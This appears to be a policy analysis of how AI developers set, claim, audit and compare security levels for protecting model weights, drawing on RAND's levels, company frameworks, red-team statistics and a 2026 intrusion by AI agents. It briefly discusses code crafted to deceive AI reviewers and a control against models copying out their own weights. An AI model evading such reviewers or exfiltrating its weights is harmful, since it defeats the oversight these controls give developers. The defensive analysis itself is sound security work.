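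Meeting the technical requirements in Part 3-3 shows only what a control system is capable of. IEC (2019) excludes target and achieved levels from that part. An AI developer that completed RAND's list on paper would likewise still need to check its working systems before claiming to have achieved SL3.

Google's recommended levels are targets. Google claims to have achieved a level only when it judges that a particular model's protection has reached the recommendation. Its phrase "generally aligned with" could describe either a target or an achieved level, so readers have to work out from the context which one Google means.

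A claim should also specify which systems it covers. Under IEC's approach, owners divide an industrial site into zones, which are groups of assets with similar risks, and set a target for each. RAND considered five environments in which weights need protection: training, research, a developer's internal use of the model, service to the public, and copies run by other organisations on their own premises. A developer might achieve SL3 for training and research but not for copies run by other organisations. It could then state that it had achieved SL3 in those two environments as of a certain date, with four substitute measures listed, and was aiming for SL3 in the others by the following year.

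### METR's template and the EU Code

*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template with wording that developers could use, drafted by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR wrote it from the point of view of an imaginary developer and revised it twice that year. METR doesn't present it as an ideal framework, and adds in the November version that it does not believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

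In the earliest version, METR has the developer promise security that meets "at least RAND SL3 security goals", with stronger protection for more dangerous models. The promise includes encrypting the weights, limiting unmonitored access to them inside the company, and guarding against insider threats. A developer that adopted this wording would be promising both to meet a security goal and to take a few specified measures.

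RAND already includes one of the named measures, encryption of the weights, at SL1 on a best-effort basis. A company could put some version of all three in place and still be an easy target for a criminal group. The promise therefore depends mostly on the SL3 goal, and the developer would have to explain why its full set of controls achieves that goal.

METR's wording can also make it unclear whether a developer must meet RAND's goal or adopt its list of measures. For a model that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, the template requires security that meets the "RAND SL3 security goal". For one that helps non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, it requires "RAND SL3 standards", which a reader could take to mean RAND's measures. For a model that substantially automates AI research, the developer must meet a goal of SL4 or higher before developing it. METR acknowledges that security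 measures for this level "have not yet been developed", so the developer would have a target, in the industrial standards' sense, that no available system could meet.

METR based the template mainly on the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The final Code, published in July 2025, requires each signatory to define a security goal by naming the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. It also lists security measures, grouped by objective. A signatory may depart from a listed measure, for instance because its infrastructure is different, but must adopt an alternative that achieves the same objective.

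This is close to the industrial model and stricter than Google's approach. Google sets RAND's measures aside as a whole, whereas a signatory to the Code has to replace each measure it drops. The objectives also make substitutes easier to judge, because they specify what a substitute has to accomplish. Under an exemption, which METR included in its later versions, a developer doesn't have to give this protection to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download.

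### Written requirements for SL5

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft from March 2026, is an attempt to turn RAND's attacker-based definition of SL5 into requirements. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from leading AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists.

The task force started from NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls with blanks for each organisation to fill in. The control on dual authorisation, for example, lets the organisation decide which actions need two people. For SL5, the task force specifies that operations on the weights need two people, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

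The draft allows more freedom on some points than on others:

- **No substitute offered.** Every network link between two facilities needs at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.
- **An equivalent allowed.** The racks that hold the most sensitive systems must block electromagnetic signals to a US National Security Agency specification "or equivalent".
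- **A substitute required under certain conditions.** Hardware must cap how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that staff need, and if they aren't, the developer must use other controls.

The last of these is a particularly good way to write a measure because it includes the assumption the measure depends on, so developers can tell when following the measure would no longer protect them.

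A developer could not credibly cite the draft to support a claim to SL5, even if it met all of these requirements. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and the task force says that many other controls are necessary.

The long preparation times also weaken Google's case for choosing controls only when a model reaches the relevant capability. Chip makers have to build some of the security features for SL5 into a chip before they finalise its design, so a developer that waited could find that no suitable chip existed. Sometimes a developer can use a substitute later. For example, an attacker might combine several permitted operations on a chip to leak data. To prevent this, a developer could ask the chip maker for firmware that checks the order of operations, or run only programs it has already verified as safe. The second approach doesn't need the chip maker's help, but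 it may be harder to put into practice. The task force also doubts that private companies can vet staff adequately without the government.

### RAND's conditional levels

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's approach to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind AI models. They list 44 ways to steal them and define five levels of protection against RAND's five tiers of attacker. The levels are their answer to a "conditional question": what would an organisation probably need if it wanted, or was expected, to protect a given insight from a given attacker?

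The condition concerns the choice of target. RAND takes no position on which insights deserve protection, and a company could reasonably aim to protect its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2. But once it has chosen a level, the measures at that level are an estimated minimum, as in the 2024 report.

A developer could therefore cite the 2026 RAND report to defend a low target, or controls that reach the same goal in a slightly different way. But the report's "descriptive" approach does not justify claiming a level while disregarding the measures. The SL5 draft is written as requirements and the RAND report as estimates, but under either one, a developer that leaves out a measure would need to explain why.

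The study's method could also help developers judge substitutes. Experts rated whether each tier of attacker could carry out an attack and whether the defences would reduce the risk. The researchers compared the two ratings to find levels that were too weak or too strong. A developer could ask experts to rate its defences twice, once with RAND's measure and once with the substitute. The ratings would still be opinions, so the developer would also need a test for an important measure.

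### A worked equivalence statement

Suppose a developer would like an AI reviewer to take the place of the second person whose approval RAND's SL3 list requires, but only for routine changes to sensitive code. The idea is realistic, since Claude was already helping Anthropic to check such changes in 2025. The developer's statement might look like this, with invented results:

| Part of the statement | Content |
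|---|---|
| Measure | Two people approve every change to sensitive code, and nobody can bypass them |
| Attack it blocks | A bribed engineer, or an outsider using an engineer's account, adds code that sends the weights out of the company |
| Substitute | One person and an AI reviewer approve routine changes; two people still approve changes to access rules and to code that handles the weights; if the AI reviewer flags a change as hostile, the engineer's account is frozen until the security team has investigated |
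| Evidence | An outside red team with working employee accounts submits 60 hostile changes disguised as routine; the AI reviewer stops all 60, while pairs of human reviewers let through 3 of the same 60 |
| Remaining gap | An attacker who studies the AI reviewer may find a disguise that the red team did not try |

The human reviewers' result is important evidence because RAND doesn't give a success rate for two-person approval, and a busy colleague may approve a change without reading it properly. Testing the original measure too gives the developer a baseline for judging whether its substitute is equivalent.

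Even with a perfect score on 60 attempts, the AI reviewer could still miss some hostile changes. If it missed one in 20 on average, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of stopping all 60 (0.95 to the power of 60). At that miss rate, an engineer who could keep trying would have a better than even chance of getting a hostile change through within 14 attempts. The statement therefore needs the rule about frozen accounts, which ends the attempts after the first failure.

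The remaining gap is more serious. The SL5 Task Force warns of code written to deceive AI reviewers, and it considers reliably detecting hostile content an unsolved research problem. A trick that fools an AI reviewer once may well work again, whereas human reviewers make varied mistakes. An attacker could also practise on a similar model elsewhere without alerting the company.

On this evidence, the substitute looks about as good as RAND's measure against an engineer who acts on impulse, but worse against a criminal group with a stolen account and months to prepare. OC3 includes both, so the developer shouldn't yet count the substitute as equivalent. The developer could try to narrow the gap by running code approved this way only on systems with no route to the weights, and then repeat the test.

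### Cost, disclosure and the choice of judge

RAND's overview of SL3 lists about 40 measures beyond those for SL1 and SL2. Testing a substitute for each would be very expensive, but a developer that followed 35 of them would need only about five statements, one for each measure it replaced. It would have to repeat some of the tests as attackers improved.

A developer may also keep a poor measure because arguing against it takes more work. A company that considers honeypots useless might install a token one to avoid the paperwork. Replacing an ineffective measure with an equally ineffective one would not improve security either. In such cases, the developer should be able to argue that its other controls already cover the attack.

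Cost is a good reason to look for a substitute, but it doesn't affect whether the substitute stops the attack. The experts in RAND's 2026 study largely separated the need for strong security from its expense. Whichever they stressed, they generally accepted both, but they disagreed about whether the benefits were worth the expense. A developer that finds every adequate option too expensive can say so and claim a lower level.

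Deciding what to disclose is harder. In the worked example, a thief who knew the test results and the remaining gap would concentrate on the AI reviewer. If the developer withheld them, the public couldn't tell whether the substitute was adequate, so someone with confidential access would have to judge it.

The industrial model is less helpful for choosing that judge. A plant's owner sets the target and checks what its suppliers have delivered, and it has a strong reason to be strict because an attack could shut down its plant. An AI developer would set the target, build much of the system and check its own work, while other people would suffer much of the harm from a theft. The SL5 draft has the same weakness because it lets a company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify its secure facilities. The task force lists as an open question whether this provides meaningful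 assurance compared with government accreditation.

An outside judge would reduce the conflict of interest, but experts' judgments also vary with their backgrounds. In RAND's 2026 study, some specialists in traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protections, such as shielding against stray signals, were necessary or worth the cost, while most experts from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. A developer that wanted to replace such a measure could therefore influence the verdict by choosing the assessor. It would have less influence if it had to agree on the test and the pass mark before anyone saw the results.

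## Can outsiders check a claim to stop a given attacker?

If a developer promises that two people must approve access to its model weights, an auditor can check by reading the access system's settings, requesting access from a single account, and comparing the log of approvals with the log of who opened the file. If the developer promises instead that it can likely stop OC3 attackers, it is making a forecast about attacks that have mostly not happened, so an outsider has to judge the claim from the design of the defences and from practice attacks.

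The absence of known thefts is weak evidence that a developer can stop a given attacker, because outsiders don't know how many capable attackers have tried. The developer may also not notice a theft, since copying the model's weights leaves the originals in place.

### What failed attacks can establish

If an outside red team makes ten independent attempts to steal the weights and all ten fail, the true success rate could still be well above zero. If each attempt has a probability *p* of working, all ten fail with probability (1 − *p*)^10, which drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 26 per cent. That 26 per cent is the 95 per cent upper bound, because at any higher rate ten failures would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. For *n* attempts that all fail, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* for large *n*.

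The table also shows what an attacker at the bound could do in ten tries and what the tests would cost if each used the full $1 million that RAND allows for an OC3 operation.

| Failed attempts in a row | Upper bound on success rate | Chance of at least one success in 10 tries at that rate | Cost of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 99.7% | $5 million |
| 10 | 26% | 95% | $10 million |
| 30 | 10% | 63% | $30 million |
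| 60 | 5% | 39% | $60 million |
| 300 | 1% | 10% | $300 million |

An attacker who succeeds 10 per cent of the time has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success in ten tries (1 − 0.9^10). Even thirty failed attacks, an unusually thorough test, would barely rule out such an attacker.

The number of tests needed depends on what "likely" means, which RAND doesn't quantify, so two honest developers could make the same claim on very different amounts of evidence. If "can likely thwart" means that a system stops more than half of OC3 attackers' operations, five failed attempts would support the claim. Fourteen failed attempts would show that the attackers' success rate is below 20 per cent, the upper limit of RAND's lowest feasibility score. If the developer means that the system would probably survive ten such operations in a row, the claim needs 44 failed attempts.

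The same formula applies to inspecting a control. If an auditor draws 300 entries at random from the access log and each has two approvals, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 per cent of all entries lack a second approval. Reading 300 entries takes very little effort, and a computer could check the whole log. This difference in effort is a large part of why measure-based claims are easier to check.

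Time is also a constraint. RAND assumes an OC3 group has several months, so if each test took four months, one red team would need ten years to run 30 tests. Ten tests with the full resources of an OC4 group would require 1,000 specialists for a year and up to $100 million. Nobody is likely to test a claim to SL4 that way, so an auditor would have to rely mostly on the design.

The arithmetic also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the system stays the same, and real tests meet these conditions only partly. A team that tries the same trick ten times learns little more than it did from the first try. Developers change their systems constantly, and if the testers get in and the developer closes the hole, the count of failed attempts starts again.

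Above all, the testers have to match the attacker. A red team works within the law and a contract, so it can't threaten an engineer's family, and few employers would let it offer their staff real bribes. Ten failed attacks on a company's software therefore put no upper bound on the chance that bribery would work. Of RAND's 38 attack vectors, 29 score above the minimum for OC3 attackers, so trying each ten times would take 290 tests. Even on the vectors they cover, the testers may be less skilled or less patient than real criminals. If real attackers were twice as likely to succeed as the testers, the upper bound on their chance of success after ten failed tests would be 52 per cent instead of 26.

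A red team can also have more advantages than the attackers it stands in for. A team that meets RAND's SL3 list starts with inside information and working credentials. Most criminals start with much less, so such a team's failure is stronger evidence that the defenses would stop them.

Some measures, such as RAND's two independent security layers at SL3, make the claim about attackers easier to test. Suppose testers make ten attempts on each layer, starting from a point already past the other layer, and all of them fail. The upper limit on an attacker's chance of success is then 26 per cent for each layer. Since an attacker has to beat both, the limit for the whole system is about 7 per cent, with roughly 90 per cent confidence. Twenty failed attempts on the whole system would give a limit of about 11 per cent at the same confidence. The advantage shrinks if the layers share a weakness, or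 if a group good enough to beat the first layer is also better than average against the second.

A developer could make an attacker-based claim much easier to assess by publishing how many attacks its testers attempted, the people, time and money behind each, the access the testers started with, the routes they were not allowed to try, and the results. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it used red-team exercises to find gaps and hired penetration testers, but it didn't give the number of attempts or their outcomes, so readers can't calculate a bound.

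### The dispute over cloud providers' staff

Tests also can't settle a claim when people disagree about who the attackers are. The most detailed public argument over whether Anthropic met its ASL-3 Security Standard depended on that question.

Anthropic doesn't run all of its models on its own machines. Customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights sit in those companies' data centres. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that this probably put Anthropic in breach of its policy. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, reasoned as follows:

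1. The standard requires Anthropic to be highly protected against "corporate espionage teams", and makes no exception for teams at its cloud providers.
2. Claude is available in many of the providers' regions, so its weights are probably in many ordinary data centres.
3. If a senior executive at a provider ordered a theft, the company's own team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. It could alter the access logs, or redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine.
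4. Someone with that much access can probably extract the weights, because most of the protections that Anthropic itself has recommended against such attacks are not yet standard in data centres.

Habryka thought a provider was unlikely to attempt such a theft. He estimated about a 6 per cent chance that Microsoft, Google or Amazon would consider it worth the risk within a year, and compared the likely scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. But he complained that Anthropic had promised to be protected against it anyway.

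Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed models, and that "cloud environments are no different". He said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the providers could extract the weights even with an executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton answered by email that the May 2025 policy update addressed the concern. That update had excluded "sophisticated" insiders from scope, meaning those with access to systems that process the weights.

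Clinton's two answers support different conclusions. If the protections hold against the providers' staff, Anthropic meets the standard as Habryka reads it. If those staff are out of scope, Anthropic can meet the standard even if the protections fail.

Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, first read "insider" to include anyone with authorised access, whoever employs them, and cited a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Habryka replied that this could extend the exclusion to 2,000 or 3,000 people, when a reader would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partner companies had authorised access to the weights. He then explained that he had been thinking of access to the weights themselves. Even after asking around, he said, he didn't know why the policy instead referred to "systems that process model weights".

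Under this narrower reading, most of the disputed people were back in scope. A data centre manager may be able to walk up to a machine without having permission to read the weights on it. Karnofsky had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, though he wasn't familiar with all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

Habryka's reading of the text was stronger. In the standard, the footnote on insiders is attached to "internal employees", an odd term for Amazon's staff. A commenter who searched RAND's report for "insider" found that the word almost always referred to employees, although one passage gives "company employees" only as an example. But Habryka had not inspected any data centre either. He inferred from public information that the weights were exposed, and Anthropic's security staff may have known of protections that he couldn't see.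 An outsider could conclude that the promise was ambiguous, but not that Anthropic had broken it.

A list of measures would have let outsiders check part of the claim. Under RAND's SL3 list, an auditor could have asked whether Anthropic shared its machines with other organisations and whether it kept the weights in only a few centrally managed locations. The second requirement looks hard for Anthropic to meet, since it serves its models from so many places. Under the SL4 list, the auditor could have asked whether the hardware protected the weights from someone with physical access to it, if a suitable product existed.

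Anthropic's 2025 report requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including multi-factor authentication, role-based access, logical separation, audit logging, penetration testing and protection against insider threats. An auditor could check each of these at each provider. But none of them specifically restricts physical access to the machines, and logical separation keeps customers apart through software. The report also names attacks on cloud providers as a threat, but in those attacks the provider is the victim rather than the thief.

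Whether a provider's staff are attackers whom Anthropic ought to stop depends on who might want the weights and how much harm they could do with them, so nobody could have settled the question with a list. A list also works poorly when the provider under suspicion supplies the evidence. Habryka pointed out that even if Anthropic could see a provider's camera footage and access logs, it would have little way to confirm that they were accurate. An auditor would need evidence that the provider couldn't alter, such as cryptographic proof from the hardware or unannounced visits by the auditor's own staff.

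After the exchange, Karnofsky was more doubtful that the policy should contain so much specific detail. But the problem came from one undefined word, and a sentence saying whether that word covered cloud providers would have mostly fixed it. Habryka suggested an explicit exception for major providers, which would have made the promise weaker but clearer. Anthropic replaced the whole policy a few months later, so nobody had to settle what the word covered.

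### Audits that exist and audits that are due

Outside auditors have examined parts of Anthropic's security, including its first design for the ASL-3 controls. Anthropic also holds four certifications or attestations that involve audits. For SOC 2 Type 2, an auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. ISO 27001 covers how an organisation manages its information security risks, ISO 42001 does the same for its AI systems, and CSA STAR Level 2 concerns cloud security.

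These audits are useful evidence that controls exist and that somebody maintains them. None of the four requires a company to show that it can stop a given tier of attacker, so a company could pass all four and still be unable to stop an OC3 group. Many companies with no secrets of comparable value hold the same certificates.

Independent researchers can test some systems without a contract, but not the ones central to Habryka's argument. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which sets the rules for outsiders who look for security flaws, excludes systems that a service provider or other third party owns or operates, even if they have an Anthropic web address. This is reasonable, since Anthropic can't authorise an attack on Amazon. Anyone who wants to test the cloud side therefore needs the provider's agreement.

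More outside review is coming in the United States. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies should have four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

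The companies agreed on dates in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

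The companies have therefore agreed to hire their auditors at least a month before the deadline for the standards, but Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but the commitments are voluntary and create no legal duty.

It may also do little to protect model weights. The controls that Mascellino describes concern models' capabilities and behavior, including whether they help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical threats. The control that comes closest to addressing theft requires that models not break into systems in unintended ways, which could apply to a model that copies its own weights out. An auditor could check every control in that description without checking whether an employee could steal the weights. The companies could address this by including weight security in their minimum standards.

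*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes an Illinois law signed in July that requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. It is the first US state law to require such audits.

How much an auditor can establish depends on the text it has to apply. If it checked each developer against the developer's own safety framework, it could confirm that Google had judged its security adequate and had reasons, but it would have no outside standard for rejecting that judgement. Anthropic now promises less than it did under the ASL-3 standard, but an auditor could check more of it. The company promises to keep its protections at least as robust as they are, so an auditor with confidential access could compare this year's controls with last year's and find out whether Anthropic had dropped or loosened any.

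If a developer had to state in advance which attackers and systems its claim covered, and which test results would count against it, an auditor could report that the claim was unsupported without having to prove that a theft would succeed.

### The October 2026 intrusion

On 26 October 2026, Cathedral, a security company founded months earlier, disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reported that the agents exploited third-party software for administration, sales, human resources and IT. Cathedral said they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

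Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems, but said the startup never reached customer conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic also said its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Anthropic added that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the business tools.

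A critic could cite the episode as evidence that Anthropic can't be ready for organised criminals, since it let a start-up read its internal messages. Anthropic's defenders could answer that the attackers got in but didn't reach the weights.

The intrusion supports neither conclusion. If it counts as one failed attempt to steal the weights, the formula for red-team tests gives an upper bound of 95 per cent on the chance of success, which rules out almost nothing. It may not count as an attempt at all, because Cathedral says that it kept its access to data to the minimum and so may have stopped well before a thief would have. It is also unclear which attacker Cathedral resembled. Twelve hours is less time than RAND gives an amateur, but the company has raised $160 million and used AI agents that most amateurs don't have.

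The breach could still have helped someone trying to steal the weights. Salary details could help a thief choose an engineer to bribe, and internal messages could help an impostor sound like a colleague. RAND counts a step towards the weights as a success in its scores, so the intrusion might qualify on one of RAND's attack vectors without showing that Anthropic fell short of SL3 or its own ASL-3 standard.

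The incident is better evidence about particular controls. Outside software had more access to Anthropic's business systems than it should have, and Tangermann reports that experts saw a wider weakness in how AI developers manage their suppliers. Monitoring caught some of the activity, though Anthropic's wording suggests that it missed the rest. An auditor could ask which connections Anthropic has since removed and which actions raised no alarm.

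The 12 hours may matter more for future tests than for any verdict on Anthropic. If AI agents can probe a company's software this quickly, a developer could run hundreds of digital attempts instead of ten. Repeated runs of the same agents would not be independent, though, and they would not test bribery or break-ins. Attackers can use such agents too, so a system that once had to survive ten serious attempts might have to survive a thousand. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success, at least one would almost certainly work.

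## Can two developers' security levels be compared?

A government would have to compare developers to find out which AI company's weights would be easiest to steal. RAND meant its levels as a shared language for such comparisons, but OpenAI doesn't use them in the parts of its policies that cover security.

### OpenAI names practices but not attackers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for the dangerous capabilities it tracks: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High in any of these areas triggers security controls, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review by AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety policies.

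For High models, OpenAI "will require" practices under six headings: threat modelling, layered defences, access management, secure development, daily security operations and audits. Some are specific enough to check. Staff must log in with multi-factor authentication from managed devices, more than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure, and outside auditors should regularly test whether the controls work. Others, such as "Embrace Zero Trust principles", are much less specific.

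The list seems to be a minimum to which OpenAI may add. The appendix that contains it uses the word "require" for security, but for safeguards against misuse it gives examples that OpenAI "could consider". OpenAI might still claim that it can drop any item, because the appendix describes its contents as illustrative and not definitive.

This makes OpenAI's policy a loose measure-based commitment. It mentions "external and internal adversaries" without specifying how capable they are. An external adversary could be an amateur or an intelligence agency, so the policy doesn't show which of RAND's five classes of attacker OpenAI means to stop.

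OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds some detail. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May to explain how it meets Californian and European legal requirements, and said the older framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. In the new document, OpenAI reports that it encrypts the weights, uses multi-party approval as one of its access controls, limits the rate of access to model parameters, screens employees and contractors, and blocks most outgoing connections from running models by default. OpenAI calls the list non-exhaustive and again names neither an attacker tier nor a RAND level.

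OpenAI's governance framework doesn't name the attackers the company intends to stop, although signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must do so. The framework is only the public summary of a fuller document that OpenAI maintains under the Code, and that document presumably names them. If so, European regulators can compare OpenAI's goal with another signatory's, but the public can't.

OpenAI's list of required practices also applies to High models, but on 1 September 2026 the company announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the higher Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The 2025 framework requires additional security controls for a Critical model even during development, but doesn't list them. OpenAI expected to update the framework before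 it had such a model, and Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way. The 2025 list is therefore at most a minimum for protecting Astra's weights.

### Eight measures at three developers

RAND's SL3 list offers a way to compare the companies' public statements even though they use different terms. The table covers eight measures from that list and three kinds of statement:

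- **Committed** means that the company's policy requires the measure for at least some models.
- **Described** means that the company reports the measure, plans it or gives it as an example, without promising to have it.
- **Not mentioned** means that the measure doesn't appear in the company's main public documents on the security of its weights.

Google's main document is its April 2026 framework. For Anthropic, the main documents are its current policy, its 2024 plan and its 2025 report on ASL-3. For OpenAI, they are the two frameworks and an announcement from November 2026.

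| RAND SL3 measure | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiparty authorisation | Described, as an example at level 3 | Described, in force for access to weights and some code changes | Committed for changes to critical infrastructure; described for access to weights |
| Restricted interfaces | Described as important for models with dangerous capabilities | Described, as a plan | Described, with limits on rate and on who has access |
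| Dedicated devices for weights | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Insider threat programme | Described, as an example at level 2+ | Described, as a plan | Described, as screening, training and monitoring |
| Honeypots | Not mentioned | Described, in use in 2025 | Not mentioned |
| Elite external red team | Described, but not as external | Described, with regular outside testers | Committed to red-teaming; an outside firm described |
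| NIST SP 800-171 or equivalent | Not mentioned | Not mentioned by name; draws on SP 800-53 | Not mentioned by name; aligned with SP 800-53 |
| Two independent layers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Committed to several layers, but not to their independence |

A company may have a security measure that it doesn't mention publicly. For example, RAND wants most employees not to know which honeypots are in use, so a company that followed the SL3 list might never mention them in public. A measure that a company does describe may also not work well.

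None of the three companies publicly commits to RAND's full version of any of the eight measures. OpenAI comes closest, on three of them, but each time it leaves out an important part, such as the independence of its security layers. OpenAI doesn't cite RAND, yet it has made more commitments to particular controls than the company that takes its level numbers from RAND.

The companies are committed to different degrees to the security measures they describe. Anthropic has promised to keep its protections at least as robust as they are, so if it dropped two-party control, it would need to replace it with something equally strong. OpenAI relies on its governance framework to meet legal duties, which gives it a reason to keep its descriptions accurate. Google only gives examples of what a level "may include".

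The row on NIST SP 800-171 is the hardest to fill in. NIST drew those requirements largely from its larger catalogue, SP 800-53, so a company that implemented the right parts of the catalogue might well have an equivalent. Anthropic writes that its security programme incorporates standards from the catalogue, and OpenAI writes that its practices align with it. Readers can't tell from either statement which controls the company chose or how it set the parameters that the catalogue leaves to each organisation.

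### Similar dangers, different kinds of promise

The companies describe one dangerous capability similarly. Google's CBRN threshold and Anthropic's for ASL-3 both concern help for people with limited resources or training. OpenAI describes models that give people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats.

Their answers on security have much less in common. Google recommends Security Level 2+, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve protections that it has only partly disclosed, and OpenAI requires its list of practices. A reader can't rank these, because the first is a goal, the second is a promise not to weaken protections, and the third is a set of controls.

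Two developers' security levels can't be compared by their numbers. RAND's SL3, Google's level 3 and Anthropic's ASL-3 are three different security standards, and Tier 3 in OpenAI's governance framework refers to how dangerous a model is, not how well the company protects it.

### What attacker descriptions can rank

A complete promise to stop attackers specifies which attackers it covers and the highest chance of success the developer would allow them. When two promises differ, one is clearly stronger if it covers every attacker the other covers and allows them no greater chance of success. If one covers more attackers but allows them a greater chance, neither is stronger overall.

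RAND's levels meet this test when compared with each other, at least up to SL4. A system at SL3 should likely stop every attacker that one at SL2 would, plus OC3 attackers. If Google and another developer both claimed RAND's levels, and both meant the same thing by "likely", anyone could rank their goals from the attacker descriptions alone, without knowing what controls either developer used.

The companies' wording rarely allows two developers' security levels to be compared. Google's Security Level 2+ and Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, as it stood in 2025, are an example. Google's extra measures address insiders, don't exclude those who work with the weights, and may include exercises that simulate advanced persistent threat groups. Anthropic put sophisticated insiders and attackers as capable as those groups out of scope, so Google's level appears to cover a wider range of attackers. But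 Anthropic's standard required the company to be "highly protected" against the attackers it did cover, which appears to be a firmer commitment than Google's, whose measures are only "designed to address risks from" attackers. Neither company gives a probability, so there is no way to say which level is stronger.

Google's and Anthropic's recommendations about AI research are hard to rank, even though both use RAND's numbers, because they may apply to different amounts of acceleration. Google recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, but doesn't define "substantially". Anthropic recommends a higher level, security roughly in line with SL4, for a model that automates or dramatically accelerates top-level research. It explained in April 2026 that its threshold for AI research refers to a doubling of the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities.

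Suppose a model increased the pace of progress by 50%. Google might recommend level 3 for it, while Anthropic's SL4 recommendation would not yet apply. If the model doubled the pace but could not replace whole research teams, Google would still recommend level 3 and Anthropic would recommend SL4. Which company is stricter depends on the model, so comparing their security levels also requires comparing the capabilities that trigger them.

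Even if developers' security goals could be clearly ranked, the ranking would not show whose security is better, because a developer may exceed a modest goal or miss an ambitious one. OpenAI can't be included in such a ranking because it doesn't publish which attackers it aims to defend against, but that isn't evidence that its weights are easier to steal.

### What lists of measures can rank

Suppose auditors gave each company a yes or no for each of the eight measures. If one company had every measure that another had, plus honeypots, and both had implemented the shared measures equally well, it would be safe to rank the first company higher. If one had honeypots but no insider threat programme and the other had the reverse, someone would have to decide which mattered more.

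Such conflicts could be common. Eight yes-or-no answers can produce 256 different results. If two companies' results were picked at random from these, the chance that one company had everything the other had would be only about 20 per cent. The real figure would be higher, because companies that take security seriously tend to adopt many measures together. But RAND's experts disagreed considerably about how much protection each measure provides, so when each company had something the other lacked, they would probably often disagree about which was more secure.

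Adding up the measures would not settle the matter, since a single missing measure can leave a route open.

A list of security measures works better as a minimum standard than as a way to rank companies. If two companies both had mature versions of everything on RAND's SL3 list, a customer could reasonably treat both as having met the estimated minimum for SL3, without knowing which was more secure. That is enough for many purposes. For example, a government deciding who may train a particularly dangerous model needs to know which companies are secure enough more than it needs to know exactly how they rank.

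### Comparing developers by attacking them

Another approach is to have the same team attack each company. This would test the defences themselves, but a reliable result would take many attempts. Suppose a team has a 10 per cent chance of stealing the weights from one company and a 30 per cent chance at another, and tries each ten times. There is about a one in five chance that it would succeed at least as often at the safer company as at the weaker one. The team would need about 62 independent attempts on each company to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. At RAND's budget of $1 million for an OC3 operation, those attempts would cost about $124 million.

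Two developers also have to be tested under similar conditions for their results to be comparable. On 2 November 2026, a week after Cathedral disclosed its intrusion at Anthropic, OpenAI announced that the start-up would help to test OpenAI's defences. Cathedral's researchers will work alongside OpenAI's staff and use OpenAI's models. If they find more weaknesses there than at Anthropic, the reason could be better access, better tools or more time rather than weaker defences.

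OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists ways to assess safeguards against misuse, including red-teaming that identifies "success per resources", meaning how far testers get for a given effort. Developers could use the same measure to compare their security against theft. Each would give testers a fixed budget, a fixed number of months and an ordinary employee's account, then report how close they came to the weights. RAND's tiers already supply the budgets and team sizes. The results would cover only the routes that testers may legally try, but they would be roughly comparable between companies.

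### Why the developers need a common measure

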